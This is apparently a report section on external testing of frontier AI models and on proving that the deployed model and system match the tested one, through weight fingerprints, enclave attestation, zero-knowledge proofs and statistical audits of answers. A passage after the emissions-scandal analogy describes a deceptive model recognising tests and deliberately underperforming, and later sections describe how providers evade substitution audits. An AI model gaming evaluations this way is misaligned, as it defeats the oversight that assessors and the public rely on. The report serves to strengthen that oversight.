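An attacker could steal or misuse any additional checkpoint or version that a developer shares. A helpful-only model is especially sensitive because it will assist with a cyberattack if asked. METR (2026) reported two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole an access key for public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

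Developers can reduce the danger by keeping the weights on their own computers and letting the assessor query the model remotely. This protects the weights much better than it protects ideas. Apollo Research notes that a developer can limit how much data leaves its machines, but an assessor who has learned a valuable training method cannot unlearn it. Developers usually rely on confidentiality agreements to protect such secrets.

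*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that assessors also need to keep their test questions private. An assessor testing 20 checkpoints on the developer's machines would therefore need new questions for each round, or would have to test all the checkpoints at once.

The developer's staff have to set up accounts, explain the software and supervise the assessor's access. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person as a liaison and using standard terms so the two sides don't have to negotiate each time. Testing 20 checkpoints doesn't have to cost 20 times as much as testing one, since the assessor can automate part of the work. But studies in which people attempt laboratory tasks with a model's help would be too expensive to repeat that often.

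Waiting for an assessor can also delay a release. Twenty business days is about a month, which is a long time for a company whose competitors release new models every few weeks. To shorten the delay, the assessor could prepare its tools and find good settings on earlier checkpoints while training continues, then spend a shorter period on the final version.

An assessor may also be worse than the developer at drawing out what the model can do. Suppose the threshold is 50%, the developer's engineers can get a score of 55%, and the assessor gets 48%. If only the assessor's result counts, the model passes with a score below the threshold because the assessor was less skilled. The developer may welcome this and has no reason to advise the assessor.

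METR's experience suggests that the problem is real. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on what the model can do. Doing so by testing alone would have required more hard tasks. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member.

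A sensible rule would be for the developer and the assessor to both test the checkpoint the assessor picked, and to count the higher score. The developer could then lower the result by withholding advice only if it also performed badly in its own test. The assessor could guard against that by trying the software and settings the developer uses in its products, which the developer has a commercial reason to make as good as possible.

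### What happened when authorities began choosing cars

European authorities used to approve new car models based on laboratory tests of cars that the manufacturers supplied. A manufacturer could prepare its test car with unusual care, and critics called cars prepared this way "golden vehicles".

The Volkswagen scandal involved a different trick. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove two Volkswagen diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board and recorded nitrogen oxide emissions many times above the American limit. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected the laboratory test and switched on the full exhaust controls only then. The software was in customers' cars, so a laboratory that picked one at random would have got the same misleading result. The researchers found the excess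 emissions because they changed the test conditions.

The European Union introduced on-road tests for new models in 2017. Since September 2020, a regulation has also required national authorities to test a minimum number of vehicles already on the market and allowed the European Commission to run its own tests. Officials can now choose cars the manufacturer has had no chance to prepare.

Diesel cars approved under the on-road test emit much less nitrogen oxide in normal driving than earlier ones. Much of this improvement came before 2020, so it was probably due more to the new test conditions than to the authorities' power to choose cars. Manufacturers also faced heavy fines and closer public attention over the same period, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any single rule.

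AI models can create a version of the Volkswagen problem for assessors. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could recognise a test, behave harmlessly during it and act differently once in use. If every checkpoint can do this, choosing one at random from a complete list will not help. The assessor would also have to control the settings to make the test resemble ordinary use, and might need white-box access to look for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming.

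## How can a deployed model be cryptographically tied to the tested one?

Suppose an assessor picks a checkpoint, tests it and finds it below the capability threshold, and the developer then releases a model under the same name. The score is evidence about the released model only if that model has the same weights as the tested checkpoint. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that an outside evaluator has no ordinary way to confirm this for a model that runs on a company's servers.

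The evidence must show that weights with a certain fingerprint got the score, and that a given reply came from weights with the same fingerprint. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) writes the second claim as y = F(W, x, r), where W is the weights, x the prompt, r the random seed used to pick among possible next words, F the program that runs the model, and y the reply. The server must not choose the seed, because it might search for one that makes the tested model produce a reply that really came from another model.

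Most researchers working on this problem want to catch companies that cut costs. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, addresses providers that secretly use a smaller model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also covers providers that skip layers, use less precise numbers or reuse answers. Dangerous capability testing raises the opposite worry, that a developer submits a weaker model for the test and serves a stronger one. The two models could also differ by accident if someone uploads the wrong file or training continues after the test. Governments may want the same evidence about each other. For example, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes states checking that powerful models are widely deployed only after their risks have been evaluated.

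### Signing a fingerprint of the weights

The simplest method uses the same kind of hash function as a sealed assessment plan:

1. The assessor hashes the weight files to get a fingerprint.
2. It tests those files on a computer it controls.
3. It signs a statement containing the fingerprint, the test, the score and the date. Only the assessor has the secret key that makes the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key.
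4. At release, someone hashes the files going into service and compares the fingerprints.

Hashing a model's weights takes little time. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, which a computer can hash in about 13 minutes at one gigabyte per second.

The assessor can also hash the weights in blocks, then hash the resulting fingerprints in pairs, repeating the pairing until one fingerprint is left. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the developer later show that a block belongs to the model without handing over the rest. For a model split into 800,000 one-megabyte blocks, the developer needs to supply only about 20 fingerprints along with the block.

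A signed fingerprint is enough to identify the weights of a model that anyone can download. Users can hash their own copy to check whether it is the one the assessor tested. If LMArena had published a fingerprint of the Llama 4 Maverick version it rated, anyone could have seen that Meta had released a different one.

A hosted model stays on the developer's servers, so users can't hash its weights. The developer could keep a copy of the tested weights, produce the right hash whenever someone asks, and answer users with another model. The assessor could send a new random number and ask for the hash of that number joined to the weights, but a correct answer would prove only that the developer still has the tested weights, not that it uses them to answer users.

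The same gap can open during the test. An assessor often has to query the model remotely for security reasons, so it doesn't handle the files and can only sign a fingerprint supplied by the developer. It could send someone to the data centre to watch the hashing and the release, but the developer could load different weights the next day.

### Following one request through an enclave

A trusted execution environment, often called an enclave, is a sealed area of a processor. It encrypts its memory and blocks access by the machine's owner and the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The chip also contains a secret signing key that nobody should be able to extract, and the chip's maker publishes the information needed to check its signatures.

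Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol that uses enclaves for both the test and the service. For one user's request, it works roughly like this:

1. The server starts the enclave. The chip hashes the software as it loads, and the software creates a fresh pair of encryption keys.
2. The developer sends in the encrypted weights. The software decrypts and hashes them, and stops if the fingerprint differs from the one in the published test result.
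3. The user's program sends a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before.
4. The chip signs a statement containing the random number, the fingerprints of the software and the weights, and the enclave's public encryption key.
5. The user's program checks the signature and makes sure the random number is its own, since otherwise the server could be replaying an old statement. It then compares the fingerprints with the published ones.
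6. The program encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can read it. The reply comes back with another signed statement that links the weights, the prompt, the reply and the test score.

Schnabl and colleagues omit replay protection from their written protocols but note that a real system would need it. The random number in steps 3 to 5 is the standard way to add it.

The chip verifies only the software, which in turn checks the model's weights. If the software contained a bug, or a hidden instruction to pass difficult prompts to another model, the chip would still produce a valid signature, so somebody has to read the code. Schnabl and colleagues propose publishing the enclave's software and build instructions so that outsiders can rebuild it and confirm that they get the same fingerprint.

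The test also takes place in an enclave. The developer loads its encrypted model, and the assessor loads its encrypted questions and scoring program. The enclave runs the test, releases a single overall result, and signs a statement that ties the result to the fingerprints of the model and the test. The statement goes into a public log. This way, an assessor could test the developer's weights with confidential biology questions without either side seeing the other's secrets. This method suits a fixed set of questions better than open-ended work, in which testers keep changing their approach after reading the model's answers.

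### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared the enclave with the same type of processor outside an enclave and with a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs language models.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on general knowledge questions |
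|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor outside an enclave, mainly because it required renting a larger machine. On the prices in Schnabl and colleagues' table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. Apart from the larger machine, most of that difference arose because the enclave had no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues summarise the overhead as 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference, but that figure compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside an enclave.

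These prices are still low enough for a test. Answering 200 questions five times each, at 500 tokens per answer, takes 500,000 tokens. In the prototype this would cost $29 and take about 75 hours, compared with 60 cents and 41 minutes on the GPU. But few customers would wait several minutes for each reply, and a frontier model would not fit on such a machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in enclave support could cut the overhead to about fivefold, but they left building such a version for future work.

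### Trusting the hardware

With attestation, users don't have to take the developer's word for what is running, but they have to trust the chip's maker. According to Song, this means trusting the maker's master keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to leaking secrets through side effects such as timing. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on several makers' hardware, so that each reader can choose which signature to believe. But more machines would then hold the weights and the questions, and a flaw in any one of them could expose both.

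Researchers with physical access to machines have defeated some secure hardware, and the makers generally reply that they don't promise protection against such attacks. NVIDIA, for example, lists "Sophisticated Physical attacks" as out of scope for its H100 GPU, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a technology company's blog post. This exclusion is reasonable when a customer rents a machine in a guarded data centre and mainly fears hackers. It is more worrying when an assessor is checking the developer, because the developer or its cloud provider has physical access to the machines. The assessor could inspect the data centre or have a third party run the servers.

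### Where companies already use attestation

Companies already sell the necessary hardware, including Amazon's enclaves and NVIDIA's H100, and some use attestation to run AI services. Google's Private AI Compute answers requests on Google's own AI chips inside a sealed platform. A machine there gets the credentials it needs only after its attestation matches "internal reference values", according to noze's account of Google's November 2025 technical brief. Apple's Private Cloud Compute goes further by letting outsiders inspect the software it runs.

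Both companies built these services to protect users' data, but a developer could use similar technology to show which weights it is serving. It would have to add the assessor's fingerprint to the values that the machines check and let outsiders see the result, since a check against Google's internal values mostly reassures Google. If the developer also makes the chips, trusting the hardware maker means trusting the developer, so an outside assessor would need other evidence.

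In June 2025, Anthropic published a related design with the security company Pattern Labs. A security chip measures each stage of a server's start-up, and another server releases the decryption keys only if the measurements are right. Anthropic described it as "just a sketch of our research to start a conversation". More commonly, a company can offer an auditor only a log of requests and replies. Customers of Amazon's Bedrock service have to switch on this logging themselves. The log proves that a request took place but, according to noze, not which weights answered it.

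### Proving a reply without revealing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration on small models in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without exchanging messages with its creator.

The developer first converts the model into a circuit, a list of all the arithmetic steps that turn an input into an output. From the circuit it produces two files, a large proving key for making proofs and a small verification key for checking them. It then runs the model on the test questions in the ordinary way and saves the answers. For each answer, it uses the proving key and the secret weights to make a proof that contains the answer and the fingerprint of the weights. Anyone with the verification key can check the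 proofs and calculate the score.

After release, a user who doubts a reply can challenge the developer to prove that it came from weights with the same fingerprint. The developer can send the reply without waiting for the proof, because it can save the input and output and do the heavy computation later. South and colleagues call this "predict, then prove".

Checking a proof can be much quicker than redoing the computation because two different polynomials of degree d can have the same value at no more than d points. The developer encodes the model's calculation in polynomials that satisfy certain equations only if every step is correct, and commits to them before it knows where they will be checked. If someone checks an equation at a point chosen at random from N possible values, an incorrect calculation passes with probability at most d/N. With d = 1,000 and N = 2¹²⁴, that limit is about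 2⁻¹¹⁴. In practice the developer hashes its own commitments to get the random point, so nobody else has to be present. To hide the weights, it also mixes random numbers into the polynomials.

Making the proofs was very slow in 2024. South and colleagues needed 3.1 seconds per proof for an image classifier with 19,800 parameters. A miniature language model with 250,000 parameters needed 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) per proof and a 219-gigabyte proving key. A language model needs a separate proof for each token in this system, so proving 1,000 one-token answers would take about 32 days on one machine, though a developer could spread the work over several. Checking a proof took less than three seconds. South and colleagues acknowledged that the computing demands of making proofs ruled out frontier models.

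### Proving times for large models

Proofs for large language models became much faster over the next two years. The two earlier figures in the table come from the review of the field in *DiFR* (2025), and the others come from 2026.

| Proof system | Model | Reported speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler by Chen and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | About 2,646 seconds per token | *DiFR* |
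| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion | 803 seconds per run of the model, after 986 seconds of preparation | *DiFR* |
| Attestable (a start-up) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens per second | noze |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion (about 17 billion active per token) | About 110 tokens per second | Pogorelec |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | Solberg |

These figures aren't directly comparable, because the teams used different hardware and didn't all prove the same thing. The figures for newer systems also include prompt tokens, which a model can process together. In Solberg's comparison per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, a large improvement but far smaller than the gap between the raw figures.

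Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and released it in November 2026. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary computer can check it in about 20 seconds. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as serving the same model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load the team tested.

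Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests uses from consumer products to checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. But according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), FlashProve is a prototype, and neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it.

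Solberg, who developed a competing system, points out that by default a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the model's top choice after the preceding text. This is weak evidence about which model is answering, since different models often choose the same next word. If a substitute chose the same token as the tested model 80% of the time, it would pass one such check 80% of the time and all of 20 independent checks about 1% of the time. FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard.

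Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices between words and the point where the model stops. However, its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. The system therefore currently suits open models, or closed models whose developer already trusts the auditor with the weights.

Users of these proofs still have to trust the software that checks them. The FlashProve team used Lean, a proof-checking language, to prove that its protocol accepts only true statements, and wrote one of its two verifiers in Lean. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that its paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so somebody has to compare them by hand. Errors in the prover are less worrying for this purpose. They might stop an honest developer from making a proof, or leak the model's weights, but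 a sound verifier would still reject false proofs.

### Proofs about a slightly different model

FlashProve and Sable both prove the calculations of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. GPUs normally use rounded decimals, so the result of a long calculation can depend slightly on the order of the steps or on which other requests the GPU is handling. A tiny difference can change one word and then everything after it, which makes an exact proof impossible.

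The whole-number version is close to the original but not identical. Solberg found that Sable's version of one model picked the same top word as the original at 86.3% of positions in a set of Wikipedia articles. FlashProve's version differed from its original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Test scores change less. Sable's versions of two other models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, but a difference of that size would matter for a model close to a capability threshold.

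A developer that serves the ordinary version may be unable to prove that an honest reply is genuine, because the whole-number version would have produced a different word. The cleanest solution is for the assessor to test the whole-number version and the developer to serve it. Customers might then get slightly worse answers, and the developer would have to give up some of the software that makes its service fast.

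Song instead checks the decimal calculation that actually ran. The developer records the calculation while serving the reply and later proves that a random sample of its parts is correct, allowing each part a margin for rounding. If at least half of the calculation is wrong, each sampled part has at least a 50% chance of exposing it, so the probability that 105 samples all miss is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A dishonest developer could keep trying for a lucky sample, but even 2⁶⁴ attempts would raise its chance of success to only about 2⁻⁴¹.

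With these settings, Song's guarantee doesn't cover a developer that alters less than half of the calculation. Song considers this acceptable because the usual ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, affect nearly all of it. This limit is less suitable for dangerous capability testing, since a developer that retrained only a few layers after the test might stay within it. Lowering the limit to 10% would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. The system is also at an early stage. Song, an independent researcher, reports that a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

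### Checking a sample of replies

Proofs are already cheap enough to use in a test. Solberg puts the cost of proving 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents, so proving 1,000 answers of that length would cost $64 and take about 26 hours on one GPU. Proving every reply to customers would be far more expensive, because generating a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the reply.

The developer could instead prove that a random sample of replies came from the tested model. If 1% of replies come from a different model, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. Sampling works poorly against rare substitutions. If a developer gave a stronger model to a few favoured customers who accounted for one reply in a million, it would take about three million checks to have the same chance of catching one.

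The developer must also commit to its replies before it learns which ones will be checked, or it could prepare clean records for those alone. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes devices that record the traffic on a data centre's network. Inspectors would examine a random sample of the records on isolated computers, and could use this to check that a company runs only approved models. The paper describes zero-knowledge proofs as a possible replacement if they mature.

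An assessor with the weights doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof. It can run the sampled prompts through the tested model and check whether the replies match, allowing for rounding differences. Song rejects this approach for the general public, who have neither the weights nor the hidden instructions that companies add to prompts. But a government institute with secure computers could have both. The check would take about as much computing as serving the sampled replies a second time, and the public would have to trust the institute's conclusion. Users would also have to accept that inspectors might read some of their conversations.

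Lighter cryptographic checks are also possible. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds for one run of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, while the paper's own protocol took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the whole calculation. The developer then reveals the values along one path through the network. This checks only a small part of the calculation and discloses the weights along that path, so a developer would probably want to limit how often outsiders could request it.

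### When the tested weights are not the released ones

The fingerprints cannot match if the assessor tested a helpful-only model, because the developer does not release that model. They also won't match if the developer quantises the model (stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory) before release.

Schnabl and colleagues' protocol has an optional step for quantisation. The developer loads the full model into an enclave, the software inside quantises it, and the chip signs a statement linking the fingerprints of the two models. This proves that the quantised model was made from the full one, but not that it is equally capable. In the prototype, the quantised model got 51.4% of general knowledge questions right, against 58.9% for the full model on a GPU, partly because of the lower precision. A full model could therefore exceed a capability threshold that its quantised copy falls below,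 even if the signed link between them is genuine. The assessor should test whichever version is more capable, or both.

An enclave could link a helpful-only model to the customer version in a similar way, and Schnabl and colleagues mention that the step could be extended to fine-tuning. The enclave would run the final training of both versions from one checkpoint and sign a statement for each. The statements would have to include fingerprints of the training data, or the developer could teach the customer version new skills at this stage without anyone noticing. This would be difficult for a frontier model, whose training takes many GPUs working together. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the available GPU enclaves supported only one GPU.

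### Lodging a fingerprint of every checkpoint

A developer could also file a fingerprint of each checkpoint with an independent body as soon as the checkpoint is produced. The body would time-stamp each fingerprint and would not need to see the weights. Hashing 200 checkpoints of 800 gigabytes each would take about 44 hours of computer time, spread over the whole training run.

This would strengthen a rule that the developer may release only listed versions, because the developer would have to decide whether to lodge a checkpoint before testing it thoroughly. Versions made later, for example by quantisation, would need a signed link to a lodged checkpoint. The fingerprints alone would not prove that each checkpoint came from the training the developer described.

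Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that zero-knowledge proofs could also verify training. They note that enforcement of rules based on training compute currently relies on developers' self-reports. Proving a whole training run is a much larger task than proving a reply, so an assessor would probably have to rely on lodged fingerprints and computing records for some time.

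| Method | What it proves | Whom to trust | Cost | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed fingerprint | These files are the ones the assessor hashed | The assessor and, for a hosted model, the developer | Minutes of hashing | Ready; sufficient for identifying downloadable weights |
| Attestation | A known program has loaded the tested weights | The chip maker, the program's reviewers, and anyone with physical access | 2.2 times an ordinary processor in the prototype; perhaps 5 times with suitable GPUs | On sale, but mainly used for privacy |
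| Zero-knowledge proof | The tested weights produce this reply, usually in a whole-number version | The cryptography and the checking software | About 72 to 94 times normal GPU time for FlashProve | Prototype |
| Rerunning a sample | The sampled replies match the tested model | The assessor, which needs the weights and prompts | About one extra run per sampled reply | Proposed |

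## How can the deployed system still differ from the tested one?

If the fingerprints match, the released service runs the tested weights, but the system built around those weights can still differ. A fingerprint could not distinguish Claude Fable 5.1 from Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, because they share the same weights. The developer adds a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before every conversation. It may also connect tools such as web search, install filters that block dangerous requests, and limit how long the model can work on an answer. Many services also have a router, a program that selects which model handles each question.

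### What can change around the same weights

In spring 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding software had got worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic's account of its investigation, traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model, which a check of the model's weights would not have detected. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten delays. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some conversations. On 16 April, it added a system prompt instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic had reversed all three changes by 20 April.

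Even the program that runs the model can affect its score. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open models on six such programs with the same weights, settings and hardware. One small reasoning model scored 78.5% on school mathematics with the reference program and 61.9% with another, Ollama. Its vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, varied by 8.9 percentage points between programs. A larger model's mathematics scores differed by only 0.1 points, but its scores on a science test differed by 5.3. The largest model had 30 billion parameters, so frontier models may behave differently. An assessor can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing on the same software that serves customers.

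Numerical precision can also change without affecting the fingerprint, because some programs reduce it when they load the file and leave the file on disk unchanged.

Routing errors can affect only some users, which makes them hard to notice. InfoQ (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs, including routing faults, that degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problems went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. It also mentions three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or faulty updates changed the system prompt of xAI's Grok.

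### What an attestation could cover

An attestation can cover any software or file that the chip or the attested program hashes, but the developer decides what to include. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) used an enclave with two kinds of files. The enclave checks "trusted" files against their hashes each time it opens them, but opens "allowed" files without checking. A developer could list the weights as trusted and the system prompt as allowed. The attestation's signature would then remain valid even if someone changed the prompt, so outsiders need to see which files are trusted and which are allowed, as well as the signature.

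| Part of the system | Could an attestation cover it? | Could the developer freeze it? |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision and serving software | Yes, with the program's settings | The precision, yes; the software needs security updates |
| System prompt | Yes | The main text, yes; details such as the date change constantly |
| Tools | The list of tools and any software in the enclave, but not what a website returns | The list, for a while; the content of websites, no |
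| Safety filters | Yes, if they run in the enclave | No, because the developer has to block new attacks |
| Routing | Yes, if the router runs in the enclave | The rules, for a while; the choice for each question, no |
| Computing budget per answer | Yes, as an upper limit | The limit, yes; the amount used varies with the question |

Attestation may slow a model only slightly on suitable hardware. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran an 8-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA H100 with and without the GPU's enclave. The enclave reduced tokens per second by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with a single request. Schnabl and colleagues had expected GPU enclaves to cost about five times as much as ordinary GPU inference. Cai's team did not compare prices, and a frontier model would need many GPUs, but the result suggests that the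 slowdown need not be an obstacle.

For parts that change often, the developer could publish a fingerprint of each new version in a public log. The attestation would then show which version handled a request, and the developer could still fix a filter the same day.

The developer can also commit to limits instead of exact settings. Suppose the assessor tested a helpful-only model with web search, a programming tool and up to 100,000 tokens of reasoning per answer. If customers get the same tools but only 20,000 tokens, the test probably overstates what they can do. If they get 500,000 tokens or a laboratory design tool, the test may understate their abilities. For dangerous capabilities, an upper limit on tools and computing therefore matters more than the default. Defaults can also change quickly. After the complaints, Anthropic raised the default in its coding software to "xhigh" for Claude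 Opus 4.7 and "high" for its other models.

### Two scores for o3

Two scores reported under the same model name can differ widely, as they did for OpenAI's o3. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI released the model the following April. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, published its own result of about 10% on 18 April 2025, according to *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025).

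OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, so the company had not hidden it. Dataconomy (2025) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said the score above 25% came from "aggressive" computing settings. The same article suggests that the two tests may have used different versions of o3, which is plausible because OpenAI announced its score about four months before it released the model.

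Epoch AI, as quoted by BusinessGhana, gave three possible reasons why its score differed from OpenAI's. OpenAI might have used more powerful agent software, allowed more computing per answer, or tested on different problems. OpenAI's score may have come from an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290.

The change of problems probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is about 29 correct answers. If the later set included the earlier one, and all 29 were among the original 180, o3 would have scored 16% on those. The remaining gap of at least nine points would have to come from the version, the software, the computing budget or chance. The published figures don't show how much each contributed.

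Outsiders also knew little about OpenAI's role in the benchmark. OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had exclusive access to some of its problems, according to Epoch AI's description of the data at Our World in Data. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that the institute needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this involvement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

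Later models have beaten both scores, but the same gap could arise in a dangerous capability test. The developer would have a reason to report the lower score, 10%, while a customer who paid for more computing might get closer to 25%.

### Comparing answers from the outside

An auditor can look for some of these differences without the developer's cooperation by sending the same prompts to the public service and to a reference copy of the model. The individual answers won't match, because words are sampled partly at random from the likely ones, so the auditor tests statistically whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source.

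Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a widely used version of this test. The auditor collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the service, and as many from the reference copy, which makes about 250 answers from each. For each prompt, it compares answers in pairs and counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then calculates

D = (average matches within the service's answers) + (average matches within the reference answers) − 2 × (average matches between the two groups).

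If both groups come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and D is close to zero. Suppose answers from the same source match at 12 of 50 positions on average, but answers from different sources match at only 10. Then D = 12 + 12 − 20 = 4. To check whether chance could explain this, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the groups 1,000 times and recalculate D each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value of 4 or more, the auditor concludes that the service and the reference copy differ.

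In simulations, the test detected quantised and watermarked versions of a model with a median probability of 77.4%. (A watermarked model favours certain words so that software can later recognise its text.) It was much worse at distinguishing a full-precision model from one stored at 16 bits per weight. In a harder version of the task that compared characters instead of tokens, the test always distinguished models from different families, but detected some swaps within the Llama family only about 75% of the time.

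Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's services failed, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the research before publication.

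A failed test does not show what changed, and the cause can be trivial. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that a version of Gao's test flagged one service every time because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the test flagged the service about 21% of the time.

### Providers that try to pass the test

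Cai and colleagues examined how a provider could avoid detection. If it used an 8-bit version of the model for only 20% of replies, Gao's test flagged it about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest provider by chance. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send them to the genuine model. Asking the model for its name is even less reliable, because a system prompt can tell it to give a different one.

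An auditor can learn much more from the probabilities a model assigns to each token than from its text, since even small changes to the weights affect them. Cai's team considers comparing these probabilities the strongest of the software checks, but many providers don't disclose them. The auditor also needs the original weights for comparison.

Zhu and colleagues made the test harder to recognise by using ordinary questions from real conversations. The auditor sends the service 100 questions, once each, and uses its own copy of the model to generate 100 answers to each. For each question, it ranks the service's answer among its own by how predictable the words are to the model. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If the service's answers cluster near one end across the questions, that suggests a different model. This test reliably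 found hidden system prompts that encouraged harmful answers, but missed nearly all 8-bit versions of two of the three models.

### Honest differences between services

Two providers can serve the same weights with different sampling settings, and a sensitive test may flag both. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore adjusted the tests to tolerate 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of each model. After this adjustment, adapted versions of Gao's and Zhu's tests failed to detect a service that took 10% of its short answers from another model, even with 200 requests.

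Their own method also uses 200 requests, each with a different prompt. The auditor calculates each answer's surprisal, a measure of how unlikely the genuine model was to produce it. The auditor then finds the single sampling temperature (how randomly the model picks words) that best fits the whole batch, which removes most of the effect of legitimate settings. The auditor counts the answers whose surprisal is still more than three standard deviations too high and compares that count with a limit based on the legitimate configurations.

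On 26 services that made no substitution, the method raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. It detected a substitute that supplied 10% of the replies at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and type of request. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform, the method detected it in at most 7% of audits with long answers, even if it supplied a quarter of the replies. This seriously limits the method's use in dangerous capability testing, where the most likely substitute is a closely related checkpoint.

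The method also flagged a service that advertised the same model but added its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that an audit with 80 requests flagged a different model 78% of the time and a change in reasoning effort 61% of the time, but a small change in temperature only 8% of the time. This sensitivity is useful to an auditor checking whether the system has changed, but an auditor checking whether the weights have changed will need other evidence.

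### Auditing a closed model

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that outside auditors usually have no copy of a closed model and often see only a fixed user interface. They can still compare two services. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao's test to compare unofficial resellers with the official services, and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" gave detectably different answers from the originals. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

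An assessor could use the same approach with a developer. During the assessment, it would save the model's answers to several hundred harmless prompts, using the system prompt and settings planned for release. After release, it would send the same prompts to the public service from ordinary customer accounts and compare the answers. It wouldn't need the weights, but it would need to be confident that the saved answers came from the model it had tested.

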